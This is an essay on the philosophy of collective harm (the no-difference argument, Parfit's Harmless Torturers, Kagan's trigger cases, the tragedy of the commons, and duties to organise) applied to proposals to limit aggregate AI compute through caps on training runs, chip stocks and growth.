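# Collective duties and limits on aggregate AI compute when no single actor causes the harm

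## Small contributions to a shared harm, and what aggregate compute means

A collective harm is a harm that many acts produce together, although no single act seems to make it better or worse. Climate change is the usual example. If enough commuters take the bus instead of driving, climate change will do less damage. But it is hard to believe that one commuter's bus ride this morning will reduce the damage, and if it won't, it is unclear what reason the damage gives anyone to leave the car at home. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, finds the same problem wherever serious harm would shrink if enough people chose differently, yet no one choice seems to matter. Buying a mass-produced T-shirt or phone is another such case.

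The same problem arises in artificial intelligence because companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Some researchers and politicians want to limit this computing power, or compute, either for each model or for all developers combined. A developer can reply, much as the commuter would, that if it stopped, its rivals would carry on and the world would be no safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has explained his own part in the race this way, saying he joined because he believed it would happen even without him.

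### The no-difference argument

In its shortest form the reasoning runs from "it won't make a difference" to "so I have no reason to do it", as Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, puts it. The philosopher Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, takes it apart more finely. With his background assumption written out as a premise of its own, it goes like this:

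1. However many other people act, the harm will be no worse if I act than if I do not.
2. If my act makes a harm no worse, that harm gives me no reason against the act.
3. Nothing else counts against the act.
4. Therefore I may do it.

Premise 1 is a strong claim because it covers every possible number of other people, which implies that my act has zero chance of making things worse. In a related argument, my act might make a difference, but the chance is too small to matter. Elga distinguishes the two, which is useful because a reply to one may not answer the other. Only someone who relies on the small chance has to explain how to weigh a tiny probability of a very large harm.

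People also accept premise 1 for different reasons. Nefsky uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's distinction between the underlying quantity that people add to and the harm that matters morally. For the commuter, the quantity is greenhouse gas in the air and the harm is what climate change does to people. The commuter admits to adding some gas and denies only that this changes the harm. A competitor who expects to be replaced makes the stronger claim that even the underlying quantity will stay the same, because a rival will add whatever the competitor holds back. This second claim is a prediction about rivals, so refuting it requires evidence about them and not just philosophical argument.

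Premise 2 is broader than it may seem. As Nefsky presents the argument in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, it threatens any moral reason for taking the bus, however slight, not just a strict duty. Critics mostly attack one of the first two premises. Some insist that the single act does, or might, make a difference, and others hold that there can be reason to act even when it does not.

Philosophers pay less attention to premise 3, because thought experiments are usually set up so that it holds. In Elga's test case, the only thing at stake is one victim's well-being. But in ordinary life, the commuter may have promised a colleague to take the bus, or the city may have closed the centre to cars. Either would be a reason not to drive, regardless of any effect on the climate.

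### How contributions combine

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how the contributions turn into harm. There are at least four ways.

- The harm can grow in proportion to the total. Each bucket that a household takes from a village tank leaves one bucket less for the rest.
- The harm can arrive when the total crosses a threshold. A footbridge carries fifty people and collapses under the fifty-first.
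- The harm can grow by steps too small to notice. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water for ten thousand thirsty men, and anyone who keeps a pint back costs each man about a drop.
- The harm can depend on the largest contribution alone. Whether a street gets any sleep depends on its loudest party, however many quieter ones there are.

Premise 1 is false in the village tank case, because a small loss is still a loss. It is also false in the footbridge case, though less obviously, because my step brings the bridge down if exactly fifty people are already on it. A walker who doesn't know how many people are on the bridge can appeal only to the argument from small chances. The case of the thirsty men supports premise 1 best, because one drop more or less seems to make no difference to how a man feels, however much he has already drunk. Elga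 calls the assumption behind such cases No Threshold, meaning that no level of the harm is worse than the level just below it.

The noisy street is different again because the largest contribution determines the harm. My loud party makes no difference if a neighbour is certain to hold one just as loud, but it causes the harm if nobody else would. In such cases, premise 1 depends on the prediction that someone would take my place.

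Ten contributions of one unit have the same total as a single contribution of ten units, but the largest contribution is one unit in the first case and ten in the second. A harm that depends only on the total will be the same in both cases, but it may differ greatly if it depends on the largest contribution.

AI seems to pose both the kind of harm that one actor can cause alone and the kind that builds up from many small contributions. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think any actor who built it, anywhere, would threaten everyone, so their concern is the first kind of harm. Other effects of AI are more cumulative. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by nineteen researchers, ties the impact of AI systems, good and bad, to how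 widely people use them, and wider use takes more compute. These effects fit the cumulative pattern only loosely, because some uses matter far more than others.

### Duties and powers

Suppose the no-difference argument fails. It is then tempting to conclude that somebody must stop the harm and that the government may make them, but this runs together four separate claims. In the commuter's city they would be:

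- this commuter has a duty to drive less;
- the city's commuters, as a group, have a duty to cut their traffic;
- the government has a duty to do something about the traffic;
- the government has the power to restrict driving.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A group might have a duty that no member can carry out alone, which leaves open what each member owes while the rest do nothing. It is also unclear who "the group" is when people share no common project, as with drivers. A government may owe its citizens breathable air even if every driver is blameless. It may also have the legal power to ban Sunday driving but no duty to do so. A city council may have a duty to protect its residents but no authority over the motorway that runs past them.

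Even the claim about the individual can concern either a single act or a pattern of acts over time. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that there is nothing wrong with taking a gas-guzzling car out on one particular sunny Sunday. Nefsky agrees about the Sunday but still thinks the driver has a duty to choose often enough over time not to drive, and no one can tell from a single drive whether the driver has met that duty.

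In AI policy, a legal limit depends most directly on the claim about power, along with a good reason to use that power. A legislature can forbid very large training runs without showing that any engineer or company has acted wrongly, just as it can set a speed limit without assuming that everyone who used to drive faster was reckless. Conversely, a company may have a moral duty to hold back that no existing law lets a court enforce.

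### What compute is, and what a limit could apply to

"Compute" can mean either the machines or the amount of calculation they do. That amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the equivalent of the car's speed.

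A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes one AI model. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model, which engineers call inference, is what happens afterwards each time someone puts a question to it. One answer takes far less compute than the training did. But a model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that all the answers together can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. The same chips can often do either job: OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by the estimate of the research group Epoch AI, and used them both for research and training and for serving its customers. (The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents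 according to their speed.)

Even the compute figure for a single training run depends on what is counted, and there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final round of pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset, and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

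A limit can apply to three quantities. One is the size of a single training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest run publicly known by mid-2026, which trained Grok 4, used about 500 times as much compute, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

Aggregate compute is the computing power that all actors together use or have available for AI. One measure of it is the total stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and five companies owned 71% of the stock. The largest data centre held about 760,000 in late May 2026, less than 4% of that total, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 due to pass a million in July. So even the largest site is a small part of aggregate compute.

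The remaining quantity is growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, and it later estimated that the new capacity companies add has been doubling about every nine months. Scher and colleagues would let a council led by the United States and China limit the yearly production of AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, raises a gentler possibility, a large public reserve of compute that governments could use to adjust how much is available in the economy. The stock can keep rising under a limit on growth. If companies added the same number of chips every quarter, additions would stop doubling, but the total would rise until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived.

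AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute is easier to limit, mostly because chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four advantages. Large clusters are hard to hide, since they fill industrial buildings and draw tens of megawatts or more. An owner can shut a user out, and while one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but there is no good unit for measuring talent. And very few firms can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces the large majority, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. By contrast, people anywhere can copy a published algorithm almost for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA method of encryption.

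These advantages have limits. Someone could hide a data centre underground, and an inspector who has found the chips does not yet know what they are computing. Counting compute also measures only the underlying quantity and not the harm, which is harder to measure, just as thirst is harder to measure than the water in Parfit's cart.

### Sixteen chips, a thousand times over

Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more than sixteen H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would fall under the rule. How long would such a cluster need to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP? One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second (989 × 10¹², at the usual 16-bit precision), and half of that is a realistic rate in practice:

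16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

The chips work twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which cuts the time to the two years that Scher and colleagues give. Either way, it is too slow to be attractive. Training Grok 4 on the same sixteen chips would take about two thousand years at the 16-bit rate.

A thousand owners with sixteen chips each would have as many chips in total as a company with one 16,000-chip cluster. Over four years, the owners together could do about 10²⁷ FLOP of work, and so could the company. But the company would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, and it could spend all four years on a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP. No small owner could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in that time without linking machines with others, which is why Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster when a network lets them work together.

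A limit of sixteen chips per cluster therefore stops the company but does not affect any of the thousand owners. A limit of 10,000 chips on the total would bind in both cases, and a limit of 20,000 would bind in neither. The right limit depends on how individual contributions combine to cause harm. If the danger comes from the single most powerful model, the company is the problem and the small owners hardly matter. If the harm instead grows with the total work AI systems do, as it might when many people run copies of a model small enough for sixteen chips, the thousand owners may together do as much harm as the company, and a limit on each cluster will not prevent it. Each owner would hold a tenth of one percent of the chips, and each could make the no-difference argument.

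## Parfit's Harmless Torturers and acts that make no noticeable difference

Philosophers often test the no-difference argument on a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which comes in two versions. In the first, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but he ends up in severe pain. In the second version, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim's switch still turns a thousand times, so every victim ends up in the same severe pain, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

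Both versions involve a million turns of a switch and differ only in how each torturer spreads his turns among the victims. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. It is hard to disagree, because otherwise torturers could avoid wrongdoing by dividing each victim's torture among themselves. But this doesn't explain why one press of the button is wrong.

### Parfit's two explanations

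One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. According to Parfit, a pain is worse if the sufferer minds it more or wants it to stop more strongly, and people can be slightly mistaken about either. Suppose a day's torture adds 1,000 units of pain to each victim, one with each turn of the switch. In the Bad Old Days, a torturer inflicted 1,000 units on one person. Now he inflicts one unit on each of 1,000 people, for the same total.

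Parfit argues that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, which many people find hard to believe. Suppose it can't. Then each of the thousand turns leaves the victim's pain no worse than it was before that turn, because he notices no difference. If "no worse than" carries over from step to step, as "no taller than" does, the severe pain at the end is no worse than the mild pain at the start. That is absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be false. Parfit rejects the assumption that victims notice whenever their pain gets worse. Rejecting the other one would not excuse the torturers, because it would mean that acts can together make a pain much worse although none of them makes it worse.

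The other explanation is based on what the torturers do together. On Parfit's principle, an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. His simplest example is two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we considered only the effects of each shot separately, we would have to conclude that neither gunman did wrong.

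To choose between the explanations, Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer acts. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as bad as the pain after five hundred turns. The lone torturer knows this and presses his button, with the same effect as one press on a normal day. Parfit is inclined to say that he acts wrongly, but knows many people who disagree. Those people can't condemn the Harmless Torturers by adding up the tiny pains each one causes, since the lone torturer causes just as many. Parfit therefore prefers to appeal to what the torturers do together, which is less controversial.

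This only works if it is clear who belongs to the group. For the gunmen, Parfit picks out the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently, which includes both gunmen and leaves out bystanders. The torturers are a harder case because, as Nefsky points out, each of them can say that the pain would be just as bad without his press, so his press is not part of the set that does the harm. By her account, Parfit later admitted that his definitions leave out the very acts he meant to include. In a draft essay, *What We Together Do* (1988), he abandoned the principle, writing that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

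### Kagan's triggers

Without that principle, a critic of the torturers has to find something that each of them does. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, tries to do this in four steps on behalf of consequentialists, who hold that only the consequences of an act can make it wrong.

1. When many acts together cause a harm, there seem to be two possibilities. Either some acts trigger a change that matters, or every act makes a change too small for anyone to notice.
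2. If some acts are triggers, anyone who acts runs a risk of triggering the harm, and that risk is bad enough to count against the act.
3. It is impossible for every change to go unnoticed, because the victim would then feel no different at the end from how he felt at the start.
4. So wherever there is a harm of this kind, some act triggers a change that matters. If no act did, there would be no harm.

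Kagan explains the risk with a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens and orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm. The 25th leads the butcher to order a crate, and 25 more chickens suffer and die. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order. The expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by the probability that the act brings it about:

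1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

On average, each purchase causes one death, just as it would if the butcher ordered one chicken from the farm after every sale. A larger crate would not change this, since a 1 in 100 chance of causing a hundred deaths also averages one death. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more than a diner enjoys the meal, so a customer who goes by expected consequences should not buy the chicken.

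He then corrects a detail: whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken one day, and the butcher orders two crates. If the fiftieth customer had walked past, the next one would have bought the fiftieth chicken, and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. The same is true of all 67 customers, so none of them made a difference. If exactly 75 people had bought a chicken, all 75 would have made a difference, because if any one of them had not, the butcher would have ordered two crates instead of three. One total in 25 is a multiple of 25, so a customer who knows nothing about the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference, and the expected harm is still one chicken.

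But if the customer knew for certain that 66 other people would buy chickens that day, her purchase would bring the total to 67 and harm no chicken. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist would then have no objection to it, apart from the example she might set for others.

Parfit had already reasoned in a similar way about voting. He puts the chance that one vote in a large swing state decides an American presidential election at about one in a hundred million. He counts two hundred million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the benefit to the average American, which can easily outweigh the trouble of voting. He also argues that nuclear engineers who ignore every one-in-a-million risk will fairly soon cause a catastrophe if there are many reactors, each with many parts that could fail on any day.

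### Can every step go unnoticed?

Kagan's claim that some step must be noticeable needs more argument, because no step in the story of the torturers seems noticeable. He imagines a single victim and a machine with a thousand switches, and supposes that the victim is asked at every setting whether he is in pain. The victim says no when all the switches are off and yes when they are all on, so his answer must change somewhere between one setting and the next. Kagan argues that it could never change if every setting felt just like its neighbour. The change may be slight. The victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten, and might miss the difference if he compared the two settings directly.

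Nefsky objected in 2011 that there may be no sharp trigger. Her objection draws on the sorites, an ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), quotes her example of a village where every angler takes one fish more than his allowance, and together they leave too few for the stock to replenish itself. Kagan would say that the stock crashed because the catch passed some exact number. Nefsky thinks there may be no sharp boundary between a stock that can replenish itself and one that can't. If there is none, then there is no decisive number, and no angler has a 1 in 25 chance, or any other chance, of pushing the catch past it.

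Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, defends a similar possibility for pain. People may be unable to tell each colour patch in a row from the next and still see that the first and last are different. "Looks the same as" does not carry over from step to step as "weighs the same as" does, and "feels the same as" may not either. This explains how every pair of neighbouring settings could seem the same when compared directly. But Kagan has already allowed for that, because his argument needs only the victim's answers to one question, and those do have to change somewhere. His argument is weaker where he infers a change in pain from a change in answer. A victim on the borderline between discomfort and pain might waver, like someone asked whether forty grains make a heap.

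Chappell replies to the fish example that only the words are vague. There may be no exact point at which a stock stops being "healthy", but each extra fish caught can still leave it slightly less able to replenish itself. If a thousand anglers together deprive the village of a thousand meals, it hardly matters for a calculation of expected harm whether each angler deprives it of one meal or one angler in a hundred deprives it of a hundred. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell adds that luck does not make the threshold vague. There is still a specific catch at which the stock crashes, even if it depends on this year's weather and nobody can find out what it is.

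This reply works better for fish than for pain, because a biologist can count the fish and measure how fast they breed, whereas a stronger current harms the victim only if it changes how he feels. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky makes the related point that one person's emissions might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making its effects on anyone worse.

### The buffer objection

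Even if there is always a trigger, a customer may be much less likely to hit it than Kagan assumes. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (Budolfson, 2018) gives the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 a month and always prints 20,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. The 18,001st sale would add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, the chance that the month's sales come to exactly 18,001 would have to be 1 in 5,000. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller.

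A rough calculation shows how much smaller. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so that about nineteen months in twenty fall within Richard's usual range. The chance of exactly 18,001 sales is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is:

5,000 shirts ÷ 80 billion ≈ 0.00000006 shirts

A bell curve may underestimate the chance of a sudden fashion, though. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each month that the shirts become a craze, and that sales in a craze are equally likely to land anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000. The chance of exactly 18,001 sales then rises to about one in a million. The expected effect rises to 0.005 shirts, which is about eighty thousand times the first estimate but still far less than one shirt.

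Budolfson thinks ordinary supply chains have buffers that work like Richard's unsold shirts. Shops sell out-of-date meat to makers of dog food. Many ranchers feed their cattle less when market conditions are bad. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the American government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, so a small change in the price of beef has little effect on the size of their herds. Even modest buffers are enough if they are reliable, because the effect of one purchase has to get through several of them to reach the farm.

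Two mistakes on Chappell's list are relevant here. One is treating a tiny chance as no chance. The other is calling a system insensitive to small changes when it responds to large ones, since enough small changes add up to a large one. Both warnings are fair, but they show only that the chance is above zero. Budolfson accepts that, but objects that the chance is too small in proportion to the harm a purchase might trigger. A stronger reply is that a buffer may grow with sales. If Richard set next year's print run a third above this year's sales, one more sale this year would add one and a third shirts to that run. The expected effect of a purchase therefore depends on how producers decide what to make, and Budolfson is right that no general argument can settle this in advance.

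Chappell also has a reply for cases where one person can't affect the outcome. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), he argues that if other people are certain to cause the harm whatever I do, I have no reason to make a useless sacrifice. The fault lies with them, not with a moral theory that excuses me from making it. It counts against a theory only if people who all follow it successfully still produce the harm together. Budolfson has an example that makes this harder to accept. He imagines factory farmers who deliberately produce and waste so many animals that no single customer could affect the number. Causing more suffering in this way would make it unobjectionable, by consequentialist standards, to buy their meat.

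The same dispute arises over climate change. Nefsky reports Budolfson's argument that if one person's drive pushed emissions past a harmful threshold, someone else's would have done so an instant later. John Broome replies that weather is chaotic, so even an instant's delay could change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that the delay could just as well make the storm milder, so the two possibilities cancel out. She thinks there is still a small chance that a drive matters, because if world emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, every drive would have made a difference. Spiekermann is more confident that large emissions matter, and cites Broome's estimate that the typical lifetime emissions of one person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life. Such an estimate applies to a particular person only if one person's extra emissions do about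 as much damage as the average, and Budolfson questions assumptions of this kind.

Another of Nefsky's objections applies even if the expected harms and benefits work out as Kagan hopes. She compares two women. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend and drives her SUV for fun on Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, mostly walks, cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Green's trips and one of Lavish's Sunday drives produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure. The two drives then have the same expected harm and benefit, so either both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds it implausible that Lavish's drive is permissible, but thinks it too strict to call Green's wrong. A consequentialist could answer that Green does the same wrong far less often, but her rare hiking trip would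 still be wrong.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky therefore looks for a reason to act that doesn't depend on the odds of hitting a trigger. She does not think taking part in something good is enough. Suppose I could give a pint of water to Parfit's thirsty men. If the pint is useless to them, Nefsky argues, it makes no sense to say that I would be doing my part to relieve them by pouring it into the cart. And if pouring counts only because it expresses solidarity, I could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. So the reason to pour must depend on something the water itself can do.

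Her answer is that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Fanciullo sets out her conditions for this in *What Is the Point of Helping*. The act must be able to form part of the cause of the result. When the person acts, it must be possible that the result will occur, and also possible that it will not, at least partly because too few people act in that way.

Adding a coin to a parking meter can fail this test. Suppose a driver finds that the meter is paid up until six o'clock and adds more money, although she knows that parking is free after six. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her money is part of the reason they don't, but there was never any chance that she would get a ticket without it. Contributing a pint of water passes the test as long as it is uncertain whether enough people will pour. A torturer's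 refusal to press his button also passes if enough of the others might still refuse. If all the others are certain to press, his refusal can't help.

Fanciullo objects with a case in which one machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding my pint seems pointless, because whether the men get relief depends only on the machine. Yet the men may go on suffering for lack of water, so Nefsky's conditions seem to hold. Nefsky could reply that machines don't act, so the men's suffering would not result from too few people acting. Fanciullo then replaces the one machine with 9,999 machines that each hold a pint and are each as likely to release it as a human helper would be. My pint would now do what it does in the original case, and it would be strange if I lost my reason to pour it in just because the other contributors are machines.

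Nefsky could drop the requirement that contributors be people and instead require many independent contributions. That would exclude the one machine and include the 9,999. But she would have to explain why independence matters, since my pint adds the same drop to each man's drink in both cases. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks argues that people have a duty to contribute only if the prospect of helping is good enough and they can raise the probability of the result to an appropriate extent. This makes the duty harder to trigger, but it also brings back the question of how likely one person is to have an effect.

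### The view that no individual acts wrongly

Others accept that these acts are not wrong. Walsh takes this view of problems such as climate change and cruelty to animals. According to Fanciullo, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö sees such cases as unfortunate but thinks no individual has done anything wrong, as when two people fail to coordinate. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who defends the Sunday driver, still holds governments responsible for acting on climate change.

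The torturers are harder for a sceptic to excuse than the driver. If a drive is innocent because it changes nothing, pressing the button would seem innocent too. The sceptic could try to separate the two cases by what the torturers intend. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, holds that people who mean to do their part in a joint project share authorship of its results. The torturers have such a project, so the sceptic could blame them and still excuse ordinary drivers, who have none.

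But someone can share in the authorship of a harm without acting wrongly. In one of Kutz's examples, you and I are having a picnic, and while I fetch the drinks you spread the blanket over a bed of flowers. Perhaps I owe the gardener an apology, but I have done nothing wrong. The torturers, unlike me, know beforehand that their project will cause harm. Nefsky asks why that knowledge should make a single press wrong if the victim would suffer just as much without it. A sceptic can still condemn the torturer for wanting to take part in torture, but this is an objection to his motive, not to the effects of his press.

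### Which disagreements are about facts

Spiekermann lists four claims that each look plausible but can't all be true. People in this debate differ over which one to give up.

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, with everyone else's acts held fixed. Parfit's original principle about what people do together contradicts this.
- An act is wrong only if it can be expected to cause harm that someone experiences. Anyone who believes in unnoticed pains that matter morally rejects this.
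- In some cases, many contributions together cause experienced harm, although no single one changes what anyone experiences. Kagan denies that there are such cases.
- It is wrong to contribute to the cause of the harm. Sceptics deny this.

Spiekermann tentatively gives up the claim that only an act's own consequences count. He thinks an act can also be wrong because of what it could cause together with acts that other people might perform.

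Of the four claims, only the one Kagan denies describes the cases themselves, and evidence can settle only part of the dispute over it. A psychologist could test whether people's reports of pain change between neighbouring settings of a machine, but the reports would not show whether a pain can be worse without seeming worse. Kagan also regards his argument as conceptual, not empirical. The buffer objection is much more open to evidence, because sales records and studies of how farmers plan their herds could show how strongly production responds to demand.

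The disagreements about Ms. Green and the lone torturer are moral, since Nefsky stipulates that the two drives have the same effects and Parfit stipulates how much pain the victims are already in. Likewise, two people could agree that a purchase has a one-in-a-billion chance of adding a billion chickens to a farm's output. One might refuse to buy because the expected harm is one chicken, while the other might think that so small a chance gives a customer no duty.

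## The overgrazed pasture and the duties of people who are not organised

Many contributors to a collective harm have more to lose by holding back than a shopper who gives up chicken, and they also know that somebody else may take whatever they give up. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin 1968) describes the best-known case, a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from its sale, worth nearly +1 to him, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

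If an extra animal cost the village exactly as much as it earned its owner, the village would break even. For a tragedy, the damage has to be larger than the gain. Suppose ten herders are each deciding whether to add an animal that is worth 1 to its owner and does damage of 2, which all ten share equally. Each extra animal then costs every herder 0.2. One herder's results look like this:

| | None of the other nine adds an animal | All nine add an animal |
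|---|---|---|
| She adds an animal | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 1 − 2.0 = −1.0 |
| She does not | 0 | −1.8 |

She is 0.8 better off if she adds the animal, whatever the others do. But if all ten reason this way, each ends up with −1 when each could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. In the table, a fine of 1 for each extra animal would be enough to remove the incentive, since adding one would then leave a herder 0.2 worse off.

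### Johnson's case against cutting back alone

In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, the philosopher Johnson (2003) takes Hardin's account of how self-interested herders will behave and asks what they ought to do. Johnson argues that a herder has no duty to reduce her flock on her own to a size that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, though many people would say she does. The only reason to cut back is to save the pasture, and a herder who acts alone can't expect to save it. Her neighbours' sheep will eat the grass that hers leave, and over time the scrupulous herders will lose their livelihood to the others. Her duty is to work for a collective agreement, and to keep to it once it exists. For modern environmental problems, that usually means a law or a treaty.

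Johnson thinks organising has two advantages over cutting back alone. A herder who calls a meeting can explain the danger and propose rules and penalties, while neighbours who merely see a smaller flock don't learn why it is smaller. Her neighbours also can't exploit her organising as they can exploit her cutting back, by grazing the grass she leaves. The meeting may still fail, and some herders will leave the work to others. Johnson treats the duty to organise as part of a general duty to promote the common good, and he doesn't think anyone can say exactly how much time it requires.

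He also sees some point in cutting back alone. People who live without a car find out where a town needs buses, and an organiser who has already reduced her own flock is more convincing.

Johnson's argument relies heavily on the prediction that neighbours will use whatever one herder gives up. He says that no single herder's use harms the pasture, yet in his payoff table each added animal causes a small loss that all the users share. If that is right, removing an animal does a little good unless another replaces it. Johnson accepts that replacement doesn't always happen. He says that when one person emits less carbon dioxide, nobody else gains a reason to emit more.

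Johnson also has trouble with a case in which people throw pebbles onto a pile that is crushing an innocent man. No pebble does harm by itself, and nobody can save the man by refusing to throw one. Johnson's reasoning about the pasture seems to imply that each person may throw. He answers that a thrower usually gives up very little by refusing, and that people already have a collective agreement not to contribute to an innocent person's death. They have no such agreement about a pasture that has only recently become overcrowded. But throwing the pebbles would surely be wrong even in a society that had never made such an agreement, because the man can complain that the throwers are killing him, whether or not they are breaking an agreement.

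### Kahn's duty not to harm

The political theorist Kahn builds on such a complaint in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*. She accepts that herders must seek an agreement, but argues that they owe this to one another as part of the duty not to harm. A traveller passing through has at most a general duty to do good, and could do it somewhere else. The herders themselves threaten the pasture, so the village can demand more of them. Kahn's argument should also persuade people who think that morality forbids harming others but doesn't require helping them.

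But it is hard to say which herder does the harm. Flocks grow by breeding, so herders mostly decide which lambs to kill rather than which sheep to add, and nobody can point to the sheep that ruined the land. The herders also have no common plan for which the village could hold them responsible as a group. Kahn calls the result an essentially aggregative harm, which comes from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms attributable to the individual acts. Hunting a species to extinction is an example even if each killing is wrong in itself, because the loss of the species is a further harm. The term is somewhat wider than collective harm, since the separate acts may each do some damage.

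Kahn does not think people must avoid every contribution to such harms. To be sure of contributing nothing, a herder would have to take all her sheep off the land, and she would then lose her livelihood, just as she would if the pasture were ruined. But she can take reasonable precautions, as people do before a firework display. Kahn thinks the best precaution is to work for an agreement. A critical mass of herders can set up rules and penalties for everyone, whereas voluntary cuts save the pasture only if almost everybody makes them.

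Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, extends this duty to problems such as climate change and gentrification. She calls it a duty to collectivise, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. It requires people to find out which institution could prevent the harm and help to create, reform or maintain it, adjusting their efforts to those of others. Depending on the country, that could mean joining a party, signing a petition or founding an organisation. Kahn prefers a government solution because governments can choose one of several workable rules, share the burdens fairly and give people confidence that others will comply.

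But governments can take years to act. For cases where serious harm is close and no agreement will come in time, Kahn adds a duty of restraint, based on Nefsky's account of helping. Under this duty, people should avoid acts that are likely to contribute to the harm while it can still be prevented. The duty ends when an effective system is in place, after which people should follow its rules and make sure it keeps working.

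Kahn uses a polluted lake to show why this duty should apply widely. Twenty people release chemical A into the lake, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. Under Parfit's original principle, only the twenty who release A would be responsible, since they are the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths. Kahn would ask all ninety to stop. She thinks it unfair to burden twenty people merely because there are fewer of them, and the gas would still form if even one of them kept releasing A.

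If each person independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the duty applies to all ninety, the chance that everyone in at least one of the three groups complies, which is enough, rises to about 56%. But six people would still die almost half the time, even though nearly everyone complied, which supports Kahn's view that restraint is only a stopgap.

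### Strangers on a train

Johnson and Kahn both tell each herder what to do. They are less clear about whether anyone has a duty to save the pasture itself, which no herder can do alone. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using an example from a 1970 paper by Virginia Held, who asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible.

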